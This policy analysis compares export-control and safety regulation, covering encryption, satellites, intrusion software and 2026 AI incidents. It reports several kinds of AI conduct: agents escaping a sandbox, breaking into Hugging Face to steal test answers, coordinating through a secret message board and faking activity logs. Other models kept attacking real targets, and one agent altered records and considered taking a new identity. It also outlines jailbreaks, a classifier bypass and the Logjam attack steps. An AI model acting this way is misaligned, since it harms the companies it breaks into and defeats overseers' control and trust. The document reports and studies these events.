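In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral, and a rejected applicant couldn't go to court. Fletcher also cited evidence that some cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear that criticism would affect their future licences. That September Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never decided it, because the government changed the rules first.

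The new rule was much narrower. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals after a technical review. They could generally go ahead if Commerce had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Developers of open-source code only had to email the government a copy or a link. Exports to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was widely available at retail, and seven countries remained off limits.

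Commerce administered both the restrictive 1996 rule and the permissive 2000 rule, so moving encryption from State to Commerce can't by itself explain why the rules loosened. The White House changed its policy between the two, while the Bernstein case was still in court and American companies were complaining about lost sales.

### How weak encryption outlasted the rules

To sell browsers and servers abroad in the 1990s, companies added weakened "export-grade" encryption to the protocols that protect web traffic. A browser and a server agree on a type of encryption at the start of each connection, so the weak versions remained available alongside the strong ones. Many server operators kept the weak versions for compatibility long after the export rules had changed.

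In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone who could intercept a connection trick certain browsers into accepting export-grade encryption, and then break it. In scans reported in Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted this encryption, as did 9.6% of secure servers at the million most popular domains.

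Two months later another team announced Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. In Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and replaces the request for ordinary encryption with one for the export-grade version.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime number and signs its reply. The signature doesn't identify the type of encryption, so the browser accepts the reply as an ordinary one.
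3. The attacker works out the secret key and can then read or alter the traffic.

The last step would normally take too long, but much of the computation depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. The researchers spent a week on each prime, after which breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. The figure was 14.8% for servers that send email over a common encrypted protocol, according to a summary by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015).

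These figures count servers that were open to attack, not how often they were attacked. The export rules were also only one cause of the vulnerabilities. FREAK needed faulty browsers, Logjam needed a badly designed protocol, and operators had had fifteen years to turn off the old encryption. But without the rules, there would have been no export-grade encryption to turn off. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concludes that the regulations weakened protocol design so much that they harmed people using modern encryption.

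Many of those people were American, although the rules applied to exports. The NSA may have learned a great deal from weakly encrypted foreign messages in the 1990s, and outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the later harm. Still, an official judging an export licence at the time had little reason to think about how secure an American website would be in 2015.

### Satellites move to State and back

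Commercial satellites come closer to a natural experiment on which agency decides. By 1996 the government had moved their export licensing from the State Department to Commerce in stages. In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. State took over licensing in March 1999, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2000). Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce under rules that BIS published in May 2014, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014).

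Congress had a serious reason for the first change. The American manufacturer Loral had helped China investigate a failed rocket launch, and critics feared that Chinese engineers would use what they learned to improve their missiles. In the Space Foundation's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Hearing Export Controls 02.09.12* (2012), the argument against loosening the rules still rests on the Loral case and on illegal transfers of American parts to China.

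The State Department licensed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, any foreign-made product containing an ITAR-controlled part also became subject to ITAR. A European company that used one such part in a satellite therefore needed American permission to sell the satellite to a customer in another country. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, responded by building an "ITAR-free" satellite with no controlled American parts. The Commerce Department's rules had fewer requirements and exempted some destinations and purposes.

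The American share of the market fell after 1999, but the published figures differ widely.

| Source | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Today (2000) | 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, 1995–99 | 38% in the first seven months of 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% of commercial satellite manufacturing, on average | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% of "space commerce" | Less than 30% by 2008 |

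*The Myth of ITAR Free*, from the think tank CSIS, gives yet another starting point, 63% of satellite manufacturing in 1996–98. These figures can't all measure the same thing. The drop in 2000 also covers only seven months, in a market where a few large orders can change everyone's share. Worldwide manufacturing revenue was falling too, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today.

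The export rules probably still contributed. The Space Review attributes a significant part of the decline to them, but not all of it. It also reports that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since the change. Keeping American satellites out of China was part of Congress's aim, but Chinese operators bought European ones instead. Lost sales to allies are better evidence that the rules were blunt. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary quoted by CSIS, complained that some European manufacturers advertised their freedom from American controls. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009. That figure is probably too high if it attributes the whole decline to export rules.

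Satellites are an imperfect test of who should decide, because Congress changed the rules and the department that applied them at the same time. State Department officials had to apply arms rules whether or not they thought a satellite was a weapon. By 2012 even the Defense Department was arguing for narrower controls than Congress had imposed. Breaking Defense reports that one of the department's studies found that the controls were undermining the American space industry. Only Congress could allow the president to move satellites back out of the arms rules.

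### Software for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a list of weapons and sensitive civilian technologies to control. Each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013 the members added to the list products related to intrusion software, which evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. Supporters hoped to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments. Pyetranker's *An Umbrella in a Hurricane* also links the amendment to growing public fear of cyberattacks.

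BIS proposed its version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export products that create, deliver or run intrusion software, or the technology for developing it, to any country except Canada. The proposal did not cover every piece of intrusion software. Security researchers replied that its definitions also covered basic tools of their work. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to show the company how an attacker could exploit it. If that discouraged people from looking for flaws, more flaws would stay unfixed.

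The researchers compared the proposal to the encryption controls of the 1990s. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) also finds historical parallels, and notes that intrusion software implicitly involves software flaws and exploits, which governments had not regulated before.

BIS never put the proposal into force. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, and in 2017 they exempted technology that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the Fable order, helped negotiate the change. BIS published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. Its licence exception for cybersecurity products covers most customers in most countries, but excludes many foreign government users and anyone the exporter knows will use a product to break into a system without permission.

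The first proposal did little direct harm because BIS asked for comments before enforcing anything. But because of the delay, the United States had no dedicated control on the surveillance tools it had agreed to restrict for eight years after the Wassenaar amendment.

### How officials narrowed the controls

BIS sometimes starts with a narrow control. In January 2020 it restricted a type of AI software that analyses satellite images and other geospatial data. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* explains that BIS used the 0Y521 series, the same temporary part of the control list that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. The control took effect at once, but BIS published a definition of the software, so any company could check whether its product had the listed features.

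| Item | First control or proposal | When the main narrowing came | Narrower tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Licence for every country but Canada, with conditional exceptions | About three years after the move to Commerce | 30-day review, notification for open-source code, separate rules for governments |
| Satellites | All satellites and parts treated as weapons | 15 years after State took over | Exemptions by destination and purpose |
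| Intrusion software | Proposed licence for every country but Canada | Six years after the proposal | Exemptions for reporting flaws, a licence exception, limits on government users |
| Geospatial software | Only software with listed features | Narrow from the start | A public, temporary classification |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for every foreign national | Two weeks after the order | Named recipients for Mythos 5 |

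These cases probably make export controls look blunter than they usually are. People remember the fights over encryption and satellites because the controls were broad, while few outside the industry hear about the many entries on the control list that define a machine tool or a sensor by its precision. A fair estimate of how often BIS overreaches would need a sample drawn from all its controls, including those nobody complained about.

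Commerce narrowed its June order much faster than it had narrowed the earlier controls. Rasser counts 18 days from the order to the end of the shutdown. Commerce only had to write another letter to one company, whereas narrowing the intrusion rule required agreement among dozens of governments and narrowing the satellite rules required an act of Congress. A letter is therefore easy to correct as well as to issue, if the company can get officials to talk to it.

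The narrower tools mostly sort customers by who they are and where they live. This works better for a satellite or an encryption program, where the government mainly objects to certain people having it, than for a faulty product. An exemption for Danish hospitals would have restored their access to Fable 5 without establishing whether the model was safe to use.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce during the Clinton administration, thinks that broad controls on satellites, encryption and chips encouraged buyers to turn to other suppliers and other countries to develop their own. But he also rejects the opposite policy of selling American technology everywhere, because some of it would inevitably reach China and Russia. Officials can easily see the danger of letting an adversary have a product, he says, while the damage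 from overcontrol is just as serious but harder to explain.

### What safety regulators do when they suspect a fault

A safety regulator can also stop something at short notice, but the law usually gives it milder options. The FDA can put a clinical hold on a drug trial, which stops researchers from giving the drug to patients. It can also hold only part of a trial, such as the highest dose, and let the rest continue. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, officials are supposed to try to resolve the problem with the company first. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the company has responded to all the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to reply.

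A vehicle recall is milder still. The manufacturer must tell owners of the affected models about the defect and repair it for free, and most owners can keep driving in the meantime. The regulator advises people to park their cars only for the most dangerous defects.

A partial hold on Fable 5 would have blocked security-related requests while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, but still let customers use the model for tasks such as contracts or homework. The administration could have objected that the blocking would depend on classifiers, which it distrusted. A crude filter that refused anything resembling a security question would have been easier to trust, but it would also have refused many harmless questions.

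Safety regulators can be just as blunt. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine for everyone after six reports of a rare and dangerous blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, so the agencies could have recommended a pause for younger women only. But they explained their reasons publicly that day, and outside experts debated the evidence in open meetings. Ten days later the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning about the risk to women under 50. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was similarly broad.

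Safety regulators can also be slow. American vehicle-safety officials considered investigating airbag failures in General Motors cars in 2007 but decided against it. In 2014 the company began recalling about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. A quick recall in 2007, even an overly broad one, would probably have saved lives.

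Safety regulators therefore don't always choose narrower remedies or act at the right time. Their main advantage is that the law sets out intermediate steps for them before a crisis begins, which is why Rasser wants Congress to create graded remedies for AI. Commerce, by contrast, had to work out its exemptions after the models had gone offline.

### What export law can't reach after an open release

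Export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. The problem is most extreme with open-weight models. If a government imposed a licence requirement the day after a release, it could punish the developer for later exports, but it couldn't remove copies already downloaded abroad.

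BIS could try to act earlier by removing the exclusion for published software. Its 1996 rule did something similar by keeping encryption software under control even when it was publicly available. Developers would probably respond with Bernstein's argument that requiring a licence to publish restrains speech. That argument fits weights less well than source code, because Fletcher relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, and people don't read billions of weights that way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

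Export controls on open models would also end open access, Just Security argues, because they would force developers to check the identity of their users. The controls would do little about Americans who misuse a model at home.

Even a perfect control on American weights would not cover most of the leading open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable. It also cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, a model with abilities like those of Fable 5 will become available for anyone to download sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. Keeping Fable away from foreigners could therefore have given defenders months, but probably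 not years, to repair their software.

Beijing has more control over these releases than Washington does. In July, Xi Jinping called for governments to "encourage open source", but in the same speech he asked them to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that China has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

A government can still control some of what people need to use an open model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints. If the developer is American, the best time to apply controls is before release, while the developer still has the only copy. The federal review apparently leaves out open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy,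 2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would take it outside the review.

Governments could also control models through the companies that distribute and run them. Many people download weights from Hugging Face, a hosting site, and rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them. MacCarthy suggests banning models that fail a safety review and enforcing the ban through these companies. Critics reply that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only those who obey the law. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and says that most businesses would still avoid a banned model even if it circulated illegally.

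He is probably right about ordinary businesses, but security officials worry most about foreign intelligence services and organised criminals, who can keep their own copies and use servers abroad. Some open models are also small enough to run on a personal device without a cloud company. A ban on using a model inside the United States isn't an export control, so for a Chinese model, Commerce would probably need the foreign-technology rules it used against Kaspersky. For an American model, it would need a new law.

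Advanced chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Export controls on them can raise a Chinese laboratory's cost of training its next model or serving millions of users, but they have little effect on a group that already has enough hardware to run a published model. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that semiconductor controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

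## What do these agencies count as a failure, and what do they leave out?

An export-control office has failed when a dangerous ability reaches the wrong person, whereas a safety regulator has failed when a product hurts people, whoever made or used it. Both would count some events as failures, such as a foreign agent using a model to poison a water supply. They are more likely to differ over a model that gives its own users harmful advice, or one that breaks into a company's network without being told to.

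### One car under two agencies

Two federal agencies already regulate the software in self-driving cars, and they judge it by different tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of crashes and injuries. Carmakers don't need its approval to sell a car, but they must report serious crashes involving automated driving and recall cars with safety defects. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software.

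BIS issued a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025, using the same powers as in the Kaspersky case for similar reasons. From model year 2027, carmakers can't import or sell passenger cars whose automated-driving software comes from a company tied to China or Russia by ownership, control or jurisdiction. A carmaker can apply for an exemption by proposing safeguards, but a good crash record wouldn't address the concern about foreign interference.

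Suppose a company in Ohio and a company in Shenzhen each sell a driving system. Over 100 million miles, cars with the Ohio system have 300 crashes that injure someone, including several with parked fire engines. Cars with the Shenzhen system have 100 injury crashes, with no common cause. NHTSA would probably find a defect in the Ohio system and get the company to fix it with a software update, but it would have no reason to act against the Shenzhen system. BIS would ban the Shenzhen system and take no action over the Ohio system's crashes. If the Ohio company then had a subsidiary in Beijing rewrite the faulty code, the repaired system could satisfy NHTSA and still break the BIS rule.

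BIS has a point, because crash reports wouldn't reveal that a supplier was willing to sabotage its cars on command. But in this example, the ban would also lead to 2,000 more injury crashes a year if Americans drove a billion miles a year with the Ohio system instead of the Shenzhen one. The ban would still prevent more crashes than it caused, on average, if the chance of a hostile update causing 200,000 of them were above 1% a year. BIS looks at what a foreign government might do and NHTSA looks at how the cars perform, but neither agency's test requires it to make this comparison.

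Advanced AI models have no equivalent of NHTSA. Axios reports that the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls before the June order, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The White House was applying to a customer the test that BIS applies to car suppliers.

### A jailbreak and a break-in

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day after officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Lawfare. A month later, some of OpenAI's models carried out a real cyberattack without anyone asking them to.

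OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where they could reach the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They guessed that the hosting site Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers.

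Hugging Face later dated the hacking to 9–13 July and counted more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The models had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI found that its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

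OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. State attorneys general (2026) told the company in a letter that it hadn't known its agent had escaped, and that it identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI noticed the activity but didn't connect it with the intrusion.

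Federal officials reacted much more quietly than they had in June. OpenAI briefed the administration before announcing the incident, according to a source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two days after the announcement, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

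| | Jailbreak of Fable 5, June | Intrusion at Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | None | Unauthorised access to a company's data and credentials |
| Commerce | Licence requirement for every foreign national, one day after officials learned of the jailbreak | No public order |
| NSA | Reviewed the jailbreak within a day | No public role |
| White House | Pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model | Science adviser briefed and monitoring |
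| Result for the developer | Both models offline that night | OpenAI shut down the prototype itself |

Five Democratic senators compared the two cases in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", but criticised the June order as opaque and unpredictable. They asked which officials decide on restrictions and how those officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. None of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

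State officials did more in public. Fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI for information, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so they can investigate even when no foreign adversary is involved.

### Why officials may have reacted differently

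There are innocent explanations for the difference. The intrusion was already over when OpenAI told the government about it, and the company says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Fable, by contrast, was on sale in June, and officials believed Anthropic was refusing to fix it. Officials had also just spent almost three weeks negotiating their way out of an order that many security experts condemned, and that experience may have made them more cautious.

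Export law was also a poor fit because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own research network, and no foreigner had to receive anything. A licence requirement wouldn't have strengthened the sandbox. Some of the federal response may have been secret, since BIS can send private letters and the FBI rarely discusses open investigations.

Criminal law is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. The June executive order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The main computer-crime statute generally punishes people who break in intentionally, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach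 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the statute when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

If a foreign state had done the same thing, the response would probably have been very different. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said people would call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and expected it to lead eventually to an indictment or sanctions (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). His comparison is a little unfair, because a foreign spy would keep trying, while OpenAI was helping to repair the damage. But the stolen credentials would have been just as useful to an attacker whoever took them.

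Favouritism is a less innocent explanation, since the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic, but Anthropic's own incidents make it less convincing. In late July the company disclosed that three Claude models had each got into a real organisation's systems during cybersecurity tests. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but kept attacking. Mythos 5 found signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third, an unreleased model, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

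Commerce had reserved the right to restrict Mythos 5 again if circumstances changed. It didn't publicly do so after this disclosure, or after UK AISI's disclosure about the same model on 4 August. Officials were much calmer than before, possibly because no foreign adversary had gained anything. Anthropic's conduct might also explain the difference, because this time it found the problem itself, halted its cybersecurity tests and told those affected. Hostility towards Anthropic can't explain it, because the company and the model were the same.

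A fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, came to light later. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed the separate batch that contained it, according to SecurityWeek. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal agencies. In one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The publicly known fixes again came from the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person.

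Administration officials presented their finished framework for reviewing models to companies in early August. According to Axios, it has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before their release. It may still provide for private reports, but the companies at the meeting weren't allowed to photograph the text. UK AISI published an incident of its own the same day. KRDO reports that the agent involved altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity after someone challenged its actions.

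Officials also seem to have overlooked a harm caused by excessive safeguards. The senators wrote that during the intrusion Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. The jailbreak order had pushed Anthropic towards stricter blocking. An agency that counts every bypass as a failure, but doesn't count refusals of defenders' requests, will tend to make safeguards too strict.

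### What the written definitions cover

Safety laws might be expected to cover an escape like this one, but California's doesn't clearly do so. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four categories:

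- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law sets the level for such risks at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

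Nobody died or was reported injured at Hugging Face, so only the last category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the exception for tests probably doesn't rule out that category, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and hadn't set out to make them attack a real company. KQED therefore overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. It was less clear in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI, since they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the intrusion caused limited financial loss.

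Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception much easier to establish, though the state would still have to find that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

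Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident to know whether it meets these conditions, although reporting is meant to get that information to the government. They would require reports of unexpected events and failed safeguards even when nobody was hurt. An office that receives many minor reports could miss an important one, but a broader definition would add little work for developers because these laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

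New York's legislature had passed a broader definition. Its June 2025 bill covered a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been more likely to qualify under that wording, which resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she secured amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

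California might have learned about the danger another way, because Cal OES, its emergency services office, also receives summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the text published by CounselStack, both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a state safety law can produce secrecy too.

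The European Union's AI Act covers more, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code lists cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights as examples of cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face intrusion could well count as one, though lawyers could dispute whether the rules covered a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

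The American executive order sets a threshold for which models the government reviews but does not define an incident, so the comparison below is only a rough guide to what each set of rules covers. The export control column refers to the grounds for an order like the one in June.

| Failure | Export control | Executive Order 14409 | California, New York and Illinois | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
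| Foreign access | The main concern | Not in the threshold, though officials help choose early users | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| Misuse | Mainly by foreign adversaries | Ability to help with cyberattacks | Only if the harm is catastrophic | If it causes serious harm or a serious cyber breach |
| Theft of weights | If they could reach a foreign adversary | Protection while the government has access | Only if someone is hurt or killed, or the harm is catastrophic | Yes, as a serious cyber breach |
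| Loss of control | No | No | Only if someone is hurt or killed, or the harm is catastrophic | A named risk to assess; reportable if the result is serious |
| Deception by a model | No | No | If it defeats the developer's controls and shows greater catastrophic risk | A source of risk to assess; reportable if the result is serious |
| Unreliability | No | No | No | A source of risk to assess; reportable if the result is serious |
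| Harm to users | No | No | Only in the cases above | Yes, if serious |

The order's threshold could still cover a model that is likely to escape, because the NSA's benchmark measures the skills that OpenAI's models used on Hugging Face. But a benchmark of ability doesn't show whether a model will attack someone without being asked. Two models could get the same score even if, as happened in Anthropic's tests, one stops when it realises its target is real and the other carries on. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria for covered models could leave gaps in the review.

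The Pentagon does care about unreliability when it buys a model, although it also treated Anthropic's limits on use as a risk.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department once had a unit that took a broader view of failure. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Its strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute worked on testing models before release, and NIST's wider programme included ways to label AI-generated content and trace its origin.

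The institute's remit began to shrink before its name changed. In March 2025 NIST sent its research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The agreement also dropped work on labelling content and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

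Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The new list omitted general public safety and individual rights. The old institute hadn't had time to do much about either, so the change mostly ended plans rather than working protections.

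CAISI still considers the problem of models that act on their own. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, including models that pursue the wrong goals even though nobody has tampered with them. A security agency can therefore deal with loss of control if it defines the problem as a threat to computer systems. That definition would include the Hugging Face intrusion but not a model that quietly gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

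Even foreign influence has received less public attention lately. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to research this and publish evaluations as appropriate. Khanna's letter also shows that CAISI hadn't stopped publishing entirely. In July, CAISI and UK AISI issued a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Cyberattacks are also the concern that determines whether the NSA reviews an American model.

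Other bodies handle most harm to ordinary users. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission can sue a company after its product has misled or injured people, but Executive Order 14409 gives the agency no role in reviewing a model before release.

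## Do security agencies produce better safety evidence?

Government testers have found serious flaws in AI products that the developers had missed, and the companies have fixed them, once within one working day. A developer could hardly have built a good safeguard for questions about nuclear weapons without government scientists. But most of the public evidence comes from CAISI and the UK's AISI, which belong to civilian departments, and it covers little besides cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese models.

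### What cleared experts can add

An outside researcher can't easily tell whether a chatbot gives away too much about building a nuclear weapon. The most sensitive design information is secret, so the researcher doesn't know which answers are right. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's warheads, employs people who know which answers are right.

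In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and Department of Energy laboratories on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic built the classifier using a list of warning signs from the NNSA. In preliminary tests on a few hundred invented prompts, it was about 96% accurate, catching 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones.

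A miss rate of 5.2% lets through about one dangerous prompt in 19. The test produced no false alarms, but it may have been too small to detect a low false-alarm rate. If it had 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags up to 3% of such prompts could still have flagged none of them by luck. At 3%, a million harmless conversations would produce 30,000 false alarms. When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, some discussions of nuclear news set off false alarms.

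Still, the NNSA was able to share what it knew about the dangers as a list of warning signs, without revealing a weapon design. It had no power over the release of Claude when it did so.

Intelligence about attackers could help safety testers. If the NSA knew that a hostile group could find software flaws but couldn't turn them into working attacks, testers could check whether a model supplied the missing skill. No published evaluation shows intelligence being used like this, though a real case would probably stay secret.

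### CAISI's work with developers

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the number of developers it works with to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. Some of its more than 40 evaluations were of unreleased models.

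Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers can't measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The best public example of this work concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in it in July 2025. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems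 the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any website they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI and UK AISI also tested early versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models. In one attack, the testers got material past the classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

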